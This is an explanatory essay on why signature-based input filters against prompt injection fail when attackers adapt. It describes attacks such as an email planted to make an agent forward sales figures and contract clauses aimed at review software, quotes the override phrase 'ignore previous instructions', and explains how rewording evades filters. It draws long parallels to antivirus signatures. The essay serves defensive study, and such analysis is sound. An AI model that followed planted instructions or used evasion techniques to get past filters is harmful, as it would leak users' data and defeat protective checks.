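# Why signature filters for prompt injection fail against attackers who adapt

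## Prompt injection, input filters and adaptive attackers

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that makes a large language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that read outside content and use tools such as email, a browser or files. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can send the attacker its owner's documents. One common defense is an input filter, a program that checks text before the model reads it and passes, flags or blocks it. The simplest filters look for phrases used in earlier attacks.

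In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence that was itself an order to write something else. GPT-3 carried out the order, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), modeling it on SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in the text of a database query. The security company Preamble had found the weakness independently but did not publicize it at first, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*.

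### One stream of text

A developer who builds on a language model writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The software then adds the user's request and any material the task requires. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool, in which a trusted prompt asks for a summary of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses and is followed by untrusted data, the candidate's CV. The software joins the prompt and the CV, which a human would read as separate documents by different authors, into a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model computes each new token from everything before it, including both the employer's instructions and any that the candidate has written into the CV.

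Conventional software is designed to keep instructions and data apart. But inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model can therefore follow instructions it finds in data, even when no attacker put them there. In June 2024, a developer tested a chatbot that looked up passages in the documentation of one of Willison's programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil because the passage it had retrieved contained a sample prompt asking for one.

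Current models receive their input in sections tagged with roles such as system, user or tool, and each role carries a different privilege. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat the output of a tool, such as a web page, as information, not as instructions. Companies train their models to respect this ranking, but the tags are only more tokens in the input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

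Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably models use role tags to identify where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to text written in the style of one role and tagged as another. The internal activity mostly matched the style rather than the tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2 percent where this mismatch with the tag was smallest to 70 percent where it was largest. This suggests that a model judges where text comes from largely by its style, which an attacker can control.

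Training can still help. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early models often obeyed a plain order written into a web page, and that newer ones do so less. It also reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Three kinds of attack have overlapping names. The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts them by who the attacker is and what they want.

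In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the application developer's. Goodside's translation examples have this form. In a jailbreak, the attacker is also the user, but is trying to make the model break its own rules, for instance by producing something its maker trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never uses the application but places instructions in content that the agent will read. The victim is often the user.

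Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. They described how an attacker could leave the injected text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or trick a user into pasting it. They also observed that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved content, and they called those filters "likely brittle".

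The categories overlap. An indirect injection can contain a jailbreak, and many people use "prompt injection" for both. Willison has argued for keeping the terms separate because prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying a filter. A request for dangerous instructions looks suspicious in any context, so a filter can learn to recognize that kind of jailbreak from examples, but an indirect injection may ask for something ordinary.

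### An email assistant and its filter

The standard illustration comes from a March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection*. A personal assistant has one tool that searches its owner's email and another that sends email. A stranger sends the owner an email containing instructions for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address.

The stranger's sentence has no effect until the owner asks for something, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The model then calls the search tool, and the software appends the new messages to the stream, after the system prompt and the owner's request. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it next calls the search tool for the sales figures and then calls the sending tool. The owner may see only a normal summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users that a very broad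 instruction, such as to review all email and take whatever action is needed, makes this easier because almost any action then seems to be part of the task.

An input filter sits between the search tool and the model. It receives the text of each message before the model does, and the software withholds any message that the filter blocks. In the simplest installation, the filter has access only to that text, not to the owner's request, the assistant's tools or the action the model is about to take. This is a serious handicap, because a colleague might send the same sentence about sales figures for good reason. The stranger's message is an attack because the owner does not want it carried out, and the filter cannot learn that from the text. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

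One of the two main kinds of filter is the signature filter, which blocks whatever matches a stored description of a known attack's form, such as a phrase, a pattern or a file fingerprint. The usual example is the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Blocking it was reasonable because, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), a version of it defeated the system prompts of OpenAI's most advanced models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. But a filter for this phrase would miss the message about sales figures, which works without it, and may well block a computer security newsletter for quoting it. David C advises caution about any such list of forbidden content, because an attacker can rephrase without limit.

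A learned detector is an input filter trained on examples of attacks and harmless text rather than written by hand. It can catch wordings that nobody listed if they are similar enough to its examples. Willison's warning to buyers applies to these detectors, since one trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for a napalm recipe and pass the message about sales figures. A model that has to detect attacks itself can have the same weakness. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it recognizes the text as tool output from one that refuses because the command resembles an attack in its training data. Only the first kind of resistance should work against new forms of attack.

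### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose 10,000 messages reach the assistant in a month, 100 of them are attacks, and the filter sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, here 90 of 189, or about 48 percent. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the filter flags only 1 percent of harmless messages, because harmless messages are far more common than attacks. If one message in 10,000 were an attack instead of one in 100, the same recall and false positive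 rate would give a precision below 1 percent.

An attack that gets through the filter can still fail, since the model may ignore it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. If 10 of 100 attempts pass the filter and the model follows 4 of them, the rate is 4 percent of attempts. If those 100 attempts were five tries at each of 20 tasks, and the four successes fell on four different tasks, the same results give a rate of 20 percent of tasks. Published studies use both units, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated.

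### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The 90 percent recall in the table applies only to those 100 attacks. It comes from a static test, in which the tester collects a fixed list of attacks beforehand, runs them against the defense and counts how many it catches. Such a test takes little effort, is repeatable and allows a fair comparison of two filters on the same attacks. It does not measure how well a filter catches attacks designed to evade it.

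An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. In the email example, the stranger whose message fails can write another one. A signature filter classifies the same text the same way every time, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing, but a wording that passes once will keep passing until somebody adds a signature for it. Trying new wordings can work even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. If each new wording had an independent 4 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87 percent. An attacker who learns something from each failure should need fewer.

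How much an attacker can learn depends on access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates three levels. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the target model, including its internal parameters. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and sees either the model's numerical scores or just its final output. The stranger with the email account may have even less access, since a failed attack on someone else's assistant usually brings no reply, but can often rent or install the same product and practice on that. David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone their attacks, and that a defender who logs failed tool calls may notice if they practice on the victim's system.

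Nasr and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing defenses on fixed sets of old attack prompts, which worked against some earlier model when first published. NIST cautions more generally that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and that any result holds only for the moment of the test.

The argument for assuming a well-informed attacker is older than computers. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Security should rest on the key alone, which users can change whenever they suspect that the enemy has it. Claude Shannon later put the point more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas reads Kerckhoffs'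 requirement as a general rule that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

A signature filter fits this rule badly. Its list of signatures is the closest thing it has to a key, but a defender cannot replace the list with a new one the way a cipher clerk changes keys, because the entries have to describe real attacks. An attacker can also learn which wordings pass by sending a few trial messages, without stealing the list.

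One can object that the principle sets a standard for ciphers, and that most people who send hostile email are neither well informed nor patient. A filter that stops the careless majority has some value even if an expert can beat it. Nasr and colleagues explicitly set this objection aside. They give the attacker large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense holds at all, and they leave the question of how many resources it takes to break one for later work. That question matters a great deal to someone running an email assistant, because a defense that can be broken may still make attacks take more resources than they are worth. A defense may also score well on a static test and still fail after an afternoon's effort.

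*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares the struggle over language models to the cat-and-mouse games that other parts of computer security have played for decades. In three of those games, defenders relied on filters. Antivirus programs compare files with signatures of known malicious software. Web application firewalls inspect requests to a website for signs of attack. Spam filters separate unwanted mail from wanted mail, and spammers, like prompt injection attackers, can rewrite a message as often as they like. Some of these filters worked better than others, and much depended on how easily an attacker could produce a new version that still worked but that the filter didn't recognize. Which of the three do prompt filters most resemble?

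## How a signature filter for prompts works and what it catches

Makers of prompt filters borrow from antivirus software. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on AI agents, models its format partly on YARA, the language analysts use to write malware signatures. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, each rule contains a pattern, the name of the input to inspect (such as the text going to the model or the arguments of a tool call) and test cases that show the rule working. Vigil, an older open-source scanner, accepts YARA signatures directly, according to its project page, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*.

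### From raw text to a verdict

A typical signature filter cleans up the text, looks for matches, adds up a score and chooses an action. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chatbots that look up answers in a company's documents.

Filters clean text before matching it because computers compare characters by their code numbers. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it have different numbers, so a signature written with one does not match text written with the other. Filters convert look-alike characters to a single form and reduce runs of spaces to one. They also decode common encodings such as Base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş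 (2026) audit their own filter for agents that use outside tools. The filter decodes seven encodings, keeps four versions of each text, including the original and an all-lowercase one, and tries every pattern on all four.

The filter then searches the cleaned text for keywords and regular expressions. A regular expression describes a set of strings in a compact notation. Here is a harmless one:

`invoice\s+(number|no\.)\s+\d{4,6}`

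The regular expression `invoice\s+(number|no\.)\s+\d{4,6}` matches the word "invoice", one or more spaces (`\s+`), either "number" or "no.", more spaces, and four to six digits (`\d{4,6}`). It matches "invoice number 20417" and "invoice no. 8812". A bookkeeper would treat "the bill numbered 20417" as the same thing, but the pattern does not match it because the notation describes only characters. Whoever writes the pattern can add "bill" as an alternative, but has to think of it first. A keyword-proximity rule is a little looser and requires only that certain words occur near each other.

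Some filters, such as the rule-based detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), flag any text that matches a single pattern. Others combine the matches into a score. The filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audit has 93 regular expressions in seven categories, such as attempts to extract the system prompt or to misuse a tool, and each category has a base score. Fifty further terms adjust the total. Words such as "debug" and "explain" suppress weak signals, since they suggest ordinary programming work. The filter flags a text if the total exceeds 50 out of 100, or if a separate check of the text's vocabulary classifies it as any type of injection.

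The last step is to act on the result. The filter that Ahmed and colleagues describe can pass the text with a warning for a later check on the model's answer, replace the matching words with a neutral placeholder, or block the input. Options between passing and blocking a text make published results hard to compare. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested a larger version of their system, which adds other checks to a set of rules, on 5,000 records. Its false positive rate was 11.70 percent if sending a text to a human reviewer counted as an alarm, and 1.51 percent if only refusals counted. The system sent 68.5 percent of all records to a reviewer, which would make it unusable in most companies.

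### Where signatures come from

People write most signatures by hand from published attacks. Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from the research literature. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched the web for 3,963 known phrases collected from papers, blogs, industry reports and public demonstrations. Publishers can also distribute signatures the way antivirus companies do. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a signature feed for the open-source filter prompt-shield. The publisher signs each release cryptographically so that every installation can check where it came from.

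All of this takes time. Ahmed and colleagues try to shorten the delay by retraining a learned detector every month on attacks that human reviewers have confirmed, so they don't have to write a new pattern for each attack.

A looser kind of signature filter stores whole attacks and flags any text that resembles one. A small language model turns each stored attack into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter also embeds each incoming text and compares its list, *a*, with each stored list, *b*, usually by cosine similarity. This is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the two lists, as vectors, point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The filter flags the text if any score is above a chosen threshold.

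*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends this method because it can recognize paraphrases and a defender can add an attack to the store without retraining anything. Many systems combine it with pattern matching. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a small example that scores each document by whether it matches any of ten regular expressions and how closely it resembles the nearest of eight handwritten sentences.

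The contents of the store still matter. The larger system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested compares texts with 565 stored examples, some of them harmless. It caught 92.4 percent of 303 attacks that were stored word for word and 83.2 percent of 642 that were not. The system also ran its rules on these texts, so the nine-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the stored copies helped.

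Munirathinam built a different similarity matcher, based on a method biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. The matcher lines up the words of a text with 187 stored attack phrases. An exact match adds 3 points, a synonym from one of 15 lists adds 2, and a mismatch or an extra word subtracts 1. A text that reproduces a four-word phrase with two words swapped for listed synonyms would score 10 of a possible 12. On a public set of 60 attacks, most of them paraphrased, adding this matcher to a pack of regular expressions raised the number caught from 1 to 14. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts that share vocabulary with attacks. The matcher alone caught 19 of 20 textbook attacks, but none after Munirathinam reworded them with the synonym lists in mind.

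### Few false alarms and many misses

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) compares handwritten patterns with a learned detector on the same 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. A list of 75 patterns reached 99.2 percent precision and 14.1 percent recall. The detector, which Corll trained on 5,000 examples, reached 88.5 percent precision and 96.0 percent recall.

The patterns' reported precision of 99.2 percent is inconsistent with their recall. A recall of 14.1 percent on 248 attacks means 35 hits, which would give a precision of 100 percent with no false alarms and 97.2 percent with one. Corll gives no error counts for the patterns but describes their false positives as near zero, and any of these precision figures would fit that description.

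Taking the published percentages as they stand, suppose 1,000 attacks arrive together with 1,113 harmless texts, the same proportion as in the test.

| | 75 patterns | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 141 | 960 |
| Attacks missed | 859 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 1 | about 125 |

An operator who reviews the pattern filter's alarms will find about 142, nearly all of them triggered by real attacks. The 859 attacks that got through triggered no alarm, so the filter looks excellent in the log. High precision is therefore weak evidence that the agent is well protected.

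People still use patterns because a learned detector can raise many false alarms in real traffic. The email example has 99 harmless messages for each attack. At that ratio, the learned detector's false positive rate of 11.2 percent would produce about 11,000 false alarms in 100,000 messages, of which only 1,000 are attacks. Few operators would let it block messages on its own. Patterns that rarely flag harmless messages can block the crudest attacks, and Corll keeps them in the full system for that purpose.

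The comparison also somewhat favors the learned detector because its training examples came from the same pool of public material as the test, although Corll removed exact duplicates. Some of the attacks were in Russian, Chinese or Arabic, and a pattern list needs separate entries for each language. Even so, the pattern list caught only 14 percent of the attacks, while Prompt Guard 2, a Meta detector that Corll used without further training, caught 44.4 percent.

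Tests on legal contracts produced a similar result for patterns and a much worse one for learned detectors. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, studied software that reviews contracts, in which the other party may plant instructions to the software. Before scoring any contracts, they wrote five regular expressions from wording published by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security risks. The patterns flagged 2 of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 contracts from a public collection. They caught 22.2 percent of the planted attacks.

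None of the eleven learned detectors in the study beat the five patterns on both measures. Four flagged more than 60 percent of the 683 commercial contracts at their standard settings. When Heimann and colleagues allowed 1 percent false positives, the best of the eleven caught 31 to 38 percent of the attacks, depending on the collection. General-purpose language models did far better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the text and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 checked its alarms, the pair caught 90.0 percent with no false positives, so the attacks were detectable. The patterns missed most of them because a planted instruction can be written as an ordinary clause in the same legal language as the rest of the contract.

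### Higher scores and what produced them

Patterns have much higher recall in other tests. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, the 93 regular expressions and their scoring rules caught 61.05 percent of 3,479 attacks, with 95.85 percent precision, and flagged 6.05 percent of 1,521 harmless records. Much of this recall came from the way the test records were built. About two thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool's output. Four of the wrappers appeared only around attacks, and each contained a suspicious phrase of its own. A rule that looked only for the openings of these four wrappers caught 72.84 percent of the attacks, more than the 93 expressions did, with no false alarms.

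On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the expressions' recall fell to 43.48 percent, while their false positive rate stayed at about 6 percent. This is probably the better estimate, but it may still be too favorable, because the authors had the same 5,000 records at hand when they developed the system. They deserve credit for publishing the audit, which replaces two earlier versions of their own paper and corrects several claims in them.

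Munirathinam ran the same pack of regular expressions on five public sets of attacks, so only the test varied.

| Test set | Content | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | mostly paraphrased attacks | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Garak | explicit orders and instructions hidden in documents | 3,294 of 5,968 (55%) |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | five attack templates applied to many tasks | 128 of 200 (64%) |
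| InjecAgent | instructions planted in tool outputs | 1,796 of 2,108 (85%) |
| LLMail-Inject | mostly explicit orders to override instructions | 978 of 1,000 (98%) |

The pack caught between 2 and 98 percent of attacks, depending on who wrote them. Attackers can choose between explicit overrides and subtler indirect injections, in which the planted instruction reads like a normal request. On the three middle sets, which together contain 8,276 attacks, the pack caught about 92 percent of the explicit overrides and about 37 percent of the indirect injections.

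The strongest evidence in favor of patterns comes from a deliberately hard test by Munirathinam. A program filled in templates to produce 50 business documents, such as emails, meeting notes and wiki pages, and planted attacks in 30 of them, written in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. Using every component except its learned detector, the filter caught 22 of the 30 attacks (73 percent) and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The component that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught nothing when tested alone, so Munirathinam credits the result to the regular expressions and the word-alignment matcher, without separating their contributions.

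The filter caught all 18 attacks that tried to send data out, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 4 of the 12 that tried to override instructions or extract the system prompt. Part of the reason may be that an attack that steals data often has to name a destination or an account. The attacker cannot always paraphrase such details away, so a signature can match them even when the rest of the wording is new.

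But harmless messages also contain addresses and account numbers, and 20 clean documents are too few to show how often a pattern for these would flag harmless messages. In a separate test, the regular expressions flagged 56 of 176 harmless requests to agents. Munirathinam attributes this to legitimate administrative requests that use the same verbs and nouns as attacks. High precision is therefore not guaranteed either, because it depends on how closely normal traffic resembles the signatures.

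### What small and template-made tests can show

The filter caught 22 of the 30 attacks. A 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 56 to 86 percent, but this understates the uncertainty because it treats the attacks as independent. All 30 came from eight templates, and a filter that catches one text made from a template will usually catch the others, so extra copies add little information.

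The contract study is an extreme case. Heimann and colleagues inserted nine attack templates into 60 contracts from each collection, for 540 attacked documents per collection. The five patterns match only the inserted text, so they catch a template in all 60 contracts or in none. Their 22.2 percent recall means they caught two of the nine templates. The standard error of a proportion *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is less than 2 percentage points if *n* is 540 and about 14 if *n* is 9. The smaller error would be badly misleading here, and even the larger one assumes that the nine templates are a random sample of the attacks people will write. Nobody knows what such a sample would look like. The false positive result is much firmer, because it rests on 1,193 real contracts that the researchers did not write.

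Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested a keyword filter for a simulated robot that takes its orders from a language model and reads text labels through a camera. The filter blocks any message that names two destinations and sends other suspicious messages to a second language model for judgment. No attack of a known form succeeded, and the filter flagged none of 20 harmless commands. Twenty commands are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flags 14 percent of harmless commands would still pass all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

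Disguised attacks succeeded in 58 of 570 trials (10.2 percent), in which 19 texts were each tried 30 times. Two of the texts accounted for all 58 successes. Three other texts got past the filter, but the robot's model did not carry them out. In an earlier run with a simplified version of the filter, the success rate was 52.6 percent, partly because that version let through a group of attacks that the rule about two destinations now blocks. Such a rule suits a robot whose normal orders name one place, but an email assistant has no equivalent because its owner might reasonably ask for almost anything.

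A small test like this can still prove that a weakness exists, because one successful attack is enough. In all 58 successes, the keyword stage had marked the message as clean, so the second model never examined it. Dorzhiev attributes the success of both texts to gaps in the keyword list. A defender could close those two gaps with a few new entries, but an attacker who knows the list can look for another.

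## Antivirus signatures and the many forms of one attack

Antivirus companies have kept lists of signatures since the late 1980s, and virus writers have looked for gaps in them ever since. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Malware, short for malicious software, includes viruses and any other program written to damage, spy on or take over a computer.

### From a captured virus to a signature

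To make a signature, an analyst takes a captured virus and picks out a sequence of bytes that occurs in every copy of it and, ideally, in no legitimate program. The scanner then searches each file for all of its stored sequences at once. A short fragment is enough, and according to *Fighting Computer Viruses*, it is quicker to recognize than a whole virus and may occur in several related ones. The best scanners of the late 1990s could check 10,000 programs for 10,000 signatures in under ten minutes. A stricter method computes a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. Changing one byte anywhere in the file gives a completely different hash.

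Fragments and hashes describe a file's form, not what it does when run, so a scanner that relies on them can miss a working virus or flag a harmless file. *Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) reports both errors. Some commercial scanners stopped detecting a virus when one capital letter in it became lowercase, although the virus still worked because its programming language, Visual Basic, ignores the difference. While editing the paper, Christodorescu and Jha also saved a draft that contained a table of virus signatures, and the antivirus program on one author's computer quarantined it, although the draft could not infect anything.

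### Viruses that rewrite themselves

Changing a virus by hand is slow, so virus writers automated the job. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen had already sketched a virus that adds random, useless statements to each new copy of itself, and noted that one virus could have very many variations.

The first common disguise was encryption. An encrypted virus carries its main code in scrambled form, with a short routine in front that unscrambles it when the program runs. Signatures taken from the main code no longer matched, but the routine had to stay readable, so analysts took signatures from that instead. Virus writers then varied the routine. W95/Memorial, a virus for Windows 95, had 96 versions of the routine, according to lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2021). An analyst can still list 96 patterns, but polymorphic viruses, such as 1260, generate far too many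 versions to list.

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reported that traditional scanning could not find the most elaborate polymorphic viruses at a reasonable cost. Antivirus companies responded with generic decryption. The scanner runs the suspect program inside a simulated computer, waits for it to unscramble itself, and searches the simulated memory for the virus's ordinary signature. This works because a polymorphic virus has to restore its original code before it can do anything.

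Metamorphic viruses have no fixed original to restore, because each copy rewrites the whole program by reordering instructions or replacing them with equivalent ones. Ször and Ferrie (2001) wrote in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that polymorphic viruses had meant the "end of days" for some scanners, and they expected metamorphic viruses for Windows to be the next challenge for most products. The following spring, *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) described a new metamorphic virus, Simile.

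Most malware authors did not need that much skill, because they could use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. Antivirus companies began to treat packing itself as suspicious. But makers of legitimate software also pack their programs, so this rule produces false alarms.

A Gartner analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Malware Scanning Moves to the Cloud* (2008) counted 1,700 new pieces of malware in 1998 and expected five million in 2008, about 3,000 times as many. Such counts treat each altered copy as a new piece, so the increase probably reflects packers and other automatic tools more than new ideas.

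### Short-lived files and late signatures

About 96 percent of the malware files that Microsoft's antivirus program blocked appeared only once, on a single computer, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017). Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2015) quotes an estimate from the telephone company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, that 70 to 90 percent of malware samples were unique to one organization. Palo Alto Networks' *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016) quotes the figure that 99 percent of malware hashes appear for 58 seconds or less. A file that appears only once has no measurable lifetime, so this figure mainly means that attackers rarely reuse a file.

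Individual campaigns show the same pattern. Microsoft (2019) described malware named Dexphot that tried to install files on thousands of devices and changed those files every 20 to 30 minutes. The security company OPSWAT extrapolated that Cerber, a program that encrypts victims' files for ransom, produced 5,760 new files a day, or one every 15 seconds. OPSWAT added that a single well-written heuristic, a rule that looks for suspicious features instead of one exact sequence, would catch most of them. Counts of unique files therefore show that hashes are a poor way to detect such malware, but they don't show how many files escape a broader rule.

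The delay before a signature exists matters more to the victim. Somebody has to obtain a sample before a signature can be written. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compared when new files first appeared on customers' computers with when they reached VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus products. The median delay was 4.4 hours, but the mean was 21 days because 12 percent of the files arrived at least three months late.

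In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) measured how long antivirus products took to detect new threats. They gathered 7,220 malware samples over a year, updated ten products the day after collection ended, and scanned every sample. The average delay was 48 days, and the products did noticeably worse on the newest samples.

| Share of samples detected | Up to 3 months old | Up to 1 month old | Up to 1 week old |
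|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| McAfee | 70.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Average of all ten | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |

The problem persisted a decade later. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, submitted newly collected malware to VirusTotal every day for 30 days. Among the Windows programs that at least one product eventually detected, fewer than half were detected on the first day, and detecting all of them took 29 days. The paper also reports that detection rates rose by at most 10 percentage points over the month, which is hard to reconcile with the low first-day figure, so I'd trust the direction more than the exact figures. At least one product also stopped recognizing more than half of the samples at some point, though most of those samples later regained their earlier detection rate.

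### What Cohen proved

Cohen showed in 1984 that better engineering could never produce a perfect scanner. His proof is short.

1. Suppose that a program D can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus, meaning that it will infect other programs when someone runs it.
2. Write a program C that contains a copy of D and begins by applying D to C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C stops without infecting anything. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
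4. In the first case D has condemned a harmless program, and in the second it has cleared a virus. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a second argument that doesn't depend on a program examining itself, so it also answers readers who may see C as a trick that no real virus would use. Take any program, prevent it from altering real files, and attach an infection to its end. The result is a virus only if the original program eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

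The proof rules out only a detector that always finishes and never errs. Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time, and that vendors choose how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. If a virus always starts with the line 1234567, a scanner can look for that line. But an attacker who knows about the scanner can change the line to 123456, and Cohen concluded that every detection scheme can be evaded by some virus.

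Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether watching a program's behavior instead of its code can detect viruses perfectly. Cohen argued that it cannot either, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. Even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that interrupts harmful actions could not be perfect, but he concedes most of Cohen's point by requiring a definition of "harmful" that is precise enough and doesn't also block useful programs.

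Cohen's remark about particular schemes and particular viruses applies to prompts, and it is more useful than the theorem to anyone writing a list of forbidden phrases. The theorem is about programs, so it does not apply directly to prompts, which are text that a model reads.

### Three scanners and eight viruses

Christodorescu and Jha tested how easily known viruses could evade antivirus scanners. They took eight Visual Basic viruses that Norton, Sophos and McAfee all detected, and used a program to produce between 31 and 5,592 variants of each. The program renamed variables, inserted useless instructions, reordered the code or encoded parts of it, without changing what the virus did. The researchers also queried the scanners to work out how much of each virus the signature covered.

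The table gives results for four of the viruses. The first figure is the share of variants the scanner missed, and the figure in parentheses is the share of the virus's text the signature covered.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% (3%) | 12% (41%) | 75% (100%) |
| Melissa | 87% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 5% (23%) |
| Lucky2 | 85% (6%) | 100% (100%) | 53% (22%) |
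| Yovp | 56% (7%) | 100% (100%) | 38% (20%) |

In the five cases where the signature was the whole virus, the scanners missed 75 to 100 percent of variants. Shorter signatures did better but still missed 5 to 85 percent. The authors warn against using the results to rank the products, and they tested no harmless files, so the table does not show how many false alarms the shorter signatures would cause. The scanners are also more than twenty years old.

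Certification laboratories at the time required a scanner to detect every virus on a list of those known to be spreading. This static test could not have revealed these weaknesses, because all three scanners recognized all eight originals.

### What vendors added and what signatures still do

Antivirus companies object, with some justification, to critics who judge them by signatures alone. According to Virus Bulletin's *Hype heuristics, signatures and the death of AV (again)* (2015), such critics are describing products from around 1990. The antivirus company G DATA (2022) says its industry still uses patterns and hashes but has combined them with other methods for at least two decades. Heuristics score suspicious features such as packing. Behavior monitors stop a running program if, for example, it starts encrypting the user's documents. Reputation systems check what is known about a file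 from other computers, and learned classifiers combine many such signals.

Microsoft describes a case from April 2017 in which a customer downloaded ransomware disguised as a font. The antivirus program had no signature for the file, but flagged it as suspicious, held it and queried Microsoft's servers. A classifier there put the chance that the file was malicious above 95 percent, and the servers generated a signature and sent it back. The exchange took eight seconds, far less than 48 days, but the classifier had to identify the malware before there was a signature for it. The new signature protected other customers only against the same file, and by Microsoft's count most malware files never appear a second time.

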